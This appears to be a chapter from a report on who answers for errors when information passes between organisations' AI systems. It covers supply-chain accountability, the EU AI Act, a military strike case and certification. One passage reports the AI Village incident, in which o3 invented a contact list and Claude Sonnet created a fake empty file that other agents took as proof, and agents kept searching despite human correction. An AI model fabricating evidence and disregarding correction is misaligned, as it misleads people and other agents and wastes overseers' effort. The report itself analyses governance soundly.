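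## Who answers for information that crosses organisations

Good tests would help the home-care service choose its suppliers, but some errors will still reach patients. Somebody then has to explain what happened, prevent a repeat and compensate anyone harmed. When the information has passed through four companies, each can plausibly say that this is another company's job.

### Many hands

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for something that many people produced together. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing makes this problem worse, because groups write most software and often build in components from elsewhere. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her reason, which is that the most visible cause of a mishap often lies somewhere other than where people made the decisions. The most visible cause of the postponed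 visit is the scheduling agent, but engineers at two other companies made the decisions that mattered, perhaps years earlier, when they chose to send readings without a time and to accept them.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) is the best-known statement of the problem for AI. When Nissenbaum wrote, a vendor usually combined the parts into one product, so the buyer had one company to complain to. Now each company often keeps control of its own component and sells access to it as a service, and data flows between the companies while the system runs. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which depends on readings from other people's thermometers.

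Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its *accountability horizon*. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. The chain may also differ from run to run. For example, a service that detects a face in a video may call another company's service to identify the person, so the full list of participants may become clear only afterwards. Researchers can't easily fill the gap either, because the evidence about who supplies whom is relatively underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

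Many laws and policies rely on risk assessment. A proper assessment requires knowing how a model was built and how people use it, but often no single company knows both, which undermines the assessment.

A large AI provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to operate without the provider. The provider can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that disclaim liability and let it change the service. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can impose consequences. If the forum can reach only the small company that deals with the public, it will penalise a company that could not have fixed the fault.

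*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In the home-care case, each criterion points to a different party. The sensor's maker contributed the undated reading, the risk model's supplier could have prevented the harm most easily, the scheduling firm controlled the booking, and the service knew best what a late visit could do to the patient. The criteria must be weighted before they can settle a dispute, but they stop a company from escaping responsibility merely because another was also at fault.

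Another response is to make compensation depend less on identifying who was at fault. According to a Jotwell review of the work by Cobbe and colleagues, the many-hands problem has prompted arguments for strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove carelessness. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive takes this approach for defective products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The patient would still have to prove that a product was defective, although courts can presume this in some technically complex cases. The patient might then win without learning which company caused the error, but the companies would need their records to divide the cost among themselves.

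### Who can see, record and stop the flow

Courts act after harm has occurred, and the options for acting earlier depend on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations.

| Situation | Who can see the flow | Who keeps records | Who can stop it |
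|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation, for the whole run | That organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | Each sees its own agents; a shared platform may monitor the whole | Each logs its own part, and joining the parts takes shared identities and logs | Each can stop its own agents; the platform can pause or suspend others |
| Nobody governs the whole | Nobody | Each logs its own agents, while other agents may have no verifiable identity | Nobody, beyond their own agents |

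People who can see and stop a flow of information may still not do so in time. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which a single operator lets agents built on several companies' models share a chat and files. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a convincing name, which other agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist, until a human stepped in. Because there was one operator and the records were open, it was at least easy to trace the false information to its source afterwards.

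Shared rules leave each company with less power to undo a mistake. In an invented example from the same report, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The buyer can stop the agent but has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to cancel the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before such deals take effect. The home-care companies could also wait a few hours before postponing a visit, so that a nurse has time to object.

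If nobody governs a network of AI systems as a whole, there may be no one to complain to. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. No operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

A company can also move between these situations without noticing. Suppose the home-care service ran all four components itself, and a patient then let a personal AI assistant answer the service's messages. The network would now include an agent that the service doesn't govern and has never tested.

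Complete records don't always show who is to blame. Reid and colleagues use the term *diffuse causation* for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They recommend deciding in advance who will answer for the outcome, such as the system's owner or whoever approved its use. This seems the most useful advice for the home-care service, because it gives the patient someone to turn to while engineers still disagree about the cause.

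Guidance on *multi-agent stability*, meaning resistance to failures that arise between agents rather than within one, divides the preventive work by role. Developers set the rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and study how errors could spread and accumulate. The organisations that deploy the agents follow those rules and test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own tests. Everyone shares the work of designing controls for the whole system and testing across deployments that use the same models or tools. These shared tasks matter most for a stale reading that crosses four companies, but they have no named owner, so the many-hands problem returns unless a contract assigns them.

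### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of this work compulsory for *high-risk* systems. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The *deployer*, which uses the system professionally, has some duties too.

| Subject | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring |
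| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Information (Article 13) | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the logs and, where appropriate, what input data the system needs |
| Use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and, if it controls the input data, make sure that they suit the purpose |
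| Value chain (Article 25) | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply |

In the home-care network, Article 13 might have been enough to prevent the error. If the risk model's instructions had specified readings less than an hour old, the service would have known to check their age.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. Cobalt notes that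 the separate transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026.

The home-care components could therefore fall under four sets of rules. The risk model probably counts as medical-device software, with duties from August 2028. The scheduling agent might count as a stand-alone system for emergency triage, with duties from December 2027, or might not be high-risk. Rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the language model's maker may already have to give documentation to companies that build on the model. A sensor that only measures is not an AI system, so the Act doesn't cover it, although medical-device law may.

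A common log format would make it easier to combine records. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the draft stage in 2025. But a shared format wouldn't match one company's device numbers to another's patient numbers.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed Act in 2023 because a customer who put a general AI service to a new, high-risk use could become responsible for how the service had been built, while the developer had no duties. The final Act partly addresses this criticism. Under Article 25, the customer still becomes the provider, but the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, so it can avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms.

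Article 72 of the Act requires each provider of a high-risk system to monitor that system after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. But nobody has to join the four logs or test the four components together unless one company counts as the provider of the whole combination. That company might be the home-care service itself, if it assembled the network and put it into use under its own name. It would then have to vouch for three or four components it can't inspect. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for harm that comes to light slowly. Contracts have to assign these responsibilities until the Act's duties apply, and for components those duties will never cover.

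### The strike on a school in Minab

The Act also excludes systems that serve only military purposes. A case from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how responsibility can stay in dispute when the information flow is secret.

According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

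Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

Official findings could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not released any by 26 November 2026. Accounts of the causes therefore rely on what officials told journalists, and the companies that made statements have an interest in the answer.

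These statements could all be true. Old intelligence could have entered the system, the software could have processed it as designed, and a person could have approved the target without knowing how old the intelligence was. That would resemble the home-care failure. But the software could also have failed to display a date it should have shown, or someone could have seen a clear warning and gone ahead. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, and different people would be to blame in each case.

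The dispute would narrow if records showed when analysts last checked the information about the site, whether the screen displayed that date, who received the warnings, and what the person who approved the strike saw. The last matters because even if "a human makes the final decision", that person may not have had a fair chance to notice the error. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked in parallel on targets prepared earlier, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. The volume is still a reason to ask whether the approver had a fair chance, since Reid and colleagues warn that people who review many automated outputs tend to over-trust them.

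The Pentagon may well have a complete trace, but protecting intelligence sources is a legitimate reason not to publish it. The obstacle may therefore be access to records rather than a lack of them. An independent investigator with security clearance could examine the records and publish conclusions without releasing the raw data. Amodei's statement suggests that, without such an investigation, even the head of a company whose model reportedly ran in the system may be unable to say what it did.

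### Trusting institutions instead of records

Most airline passengers board without knowing which company maintained the engines. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, which, as Reid and colleagues note, work together under rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization. People who pay by card don't follow the payment through the banks either. They trust that somebody inspects the system, that they will get their money back if it fails, and that somebody will correct the fault.

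If this works for aircraft, the nurse doesn't need a trace of the visit list. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) support the objection with a different argument. They argue that people trust a combination of institutions, professionals and ways to hold them accountable, never an AI system alone. A patient trusts the nurse and the clinic, and the software only as part of them. The objection also fits Ferrario's view that someone else may hold the evidence, as long as a reliable route connects it to the user.

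Traceability is still necessary, even though the objection is right about users. Air accident investigators depend on flight recorders and maintenance logs, and a bank can't reverse a payment it has no record of. Passengers can ignore the records because professionals read them. Payment companies are already extending this approach to AI agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This means the institutions can follow the payment without the cardholder having to.

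Comparable institutions for AI are also less developed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where US operators must report incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and with medicines, whose makers must track harmful effects after sale. The United States has no general equivalent for organisations that use AI. Most AI networks are not inspected as airlines are, so a nurse has less reason to trust them than a passenger has to trust an airline.

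Errors in information are also harder for institutions to notice and repair. An aircraft crash is obvious, and a bank can refund a wrong payment in full. But a patient whose visit moved from Tuesday to Friday because the list was wrong may never learn of the error, and nobody can give back the lost days.

Amugongo and colleagues add that distrust can be reasonable, for example among people whom institutions have watched or excluded. They recommend long-term work with the communities a system affects, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships. For the home-care service, this could mean letting patients and nurses help decide what happens when a reading is missing. Their argument is philosophical, with examples from healthcare and education, so it doesn't show how much this involvement would change people's trust. Still, patients who helped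 choose the rule have a better reason to accept its results, which a log can't give them.

### Independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose one of the missing institutions: independent bodies that certify AI systems, so that buyers can recognise the good ones. Their argument relies on George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, so careful sellers can't recover the cost of their care. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

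They compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, technical benchmarks and companies' own tools. By their own scoring, only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, gives buyers a strong signal. Three give a partial signal and six give none. They also found that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A new scheme should, in their view, meet five requirements:

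- Its results allow buyers to compare systems.
- It assesses systems in use and not only models.
- It measures benefits as well as risks.
- The assessors have no conflict of interest with the AI industry.
- It produces a signal that buyers can act on.

Advocates of certification answer two objections. The first is that companies lack the necessary data. They reply that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and check. The second is that this is a job for the law. They reply that legislation is slow and sets a minimum, while certification can start sooner and reward companies that do more. They cite SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect customers' data, which became almost compulsory once large customers began to demand it.

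The proposal would help the home-care service choose suppliers, and SOC 2 is an encouraging precedent because no government had to act. But the first reply works less well for a small sensor maker than for large developers, and worst for a network whose logs nobody has combined. The proposal also has no results from a working scheme. A certificate means little if the certifier rarely turns down bad systems, and a certifier that depends on fees from suppliers has a reason to be lenient. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise this danger and call for public-interest governance, open methods and regular checks that different certifiers reach the same results.

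A more basic limit of certification is that certifying four components doesn't certify the network they form, because components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Somebody would have to certify the whole network, and then decide which of its 48 changes a year require a new assessment. A certificate for the network would still be useful if it covered whether the companies can join their records, who answers for errors and how quickly the companies correct them, because these management arrangements change much less often than the models do.

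Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire LEED, a green-building rating system that awards certificates at four levels without requiring perfection on any one criterion. If an AI certificate worked like this, a supplier that accepts undated readings could still earn a good rating by providing excellent evidence of benefit. Safety checks and records should therefore be required for any certificate, with partial credit only for what goes beyond them.

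### Contesting a result and getting it corrected

Certification assesses a system in general, but it doesn't help the particular patient whose visit has moved. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, looks at agentic systems from the position of such a person, the author's grandmother, who needs to renew her passport through an AI service. Alglave, a computer scientist, lists ten "trust pillars" that could justify her relying on it. Three concern what happens when something goes wrong:

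- *Accountability*: the passport office owns the process and can intervene.
- *Contestability*: she has a practical way to challenge a rejection.
- *Redress*: she has a practical way to get an error corrected.

Organisations can correct many everyday errors without traceability. If the grandmother can get her passport by complaining to one office, she does not need to know which component misread her photograph. The home-care service could restore the visit of any patient who telephones to object, without asking for proof or finding the cause. That would be quick and humane, and cheap as long as few patients call.

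Alglave doesn't offer them as a substitute, though. The same list includes *provenance* and *checkability*, and a challenge often depends on both. Without a record, a patient who says that the reading was old can't prove it, and the service can't confirm it. One solution is to put the burden of proof on the service, so that the visit goes ahead unless the service can show what the postponement was based on. The patient can then challenge a postponement without having a record, which gives the service a strong reason to keep one.

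People can also contest a decision only if they know about it, and a patient may mistake a postponed visit for an ordinary change to the calendar. The service would have to tell patients that their visit had moved, that software had played a part, and whom to call. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but only for stand-alone uses. If the risk model counts as a medical device, the patient may not have this right.

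Complaints also come more often from people with the time and confidence to make them. Patients who are confused or very ill are less likely to call and more likely to need the visit. The service has to find errors for these patients itself, by checking a sample of postponed visits or flagging those postponed based on undated readings.

Redress for one patient does not fix the fault in the network either. If the service restores a visit after every complaint but never looks for the cause, the sensor's maker will not hear about the fault, and the next old reading will delay another patient's visit.
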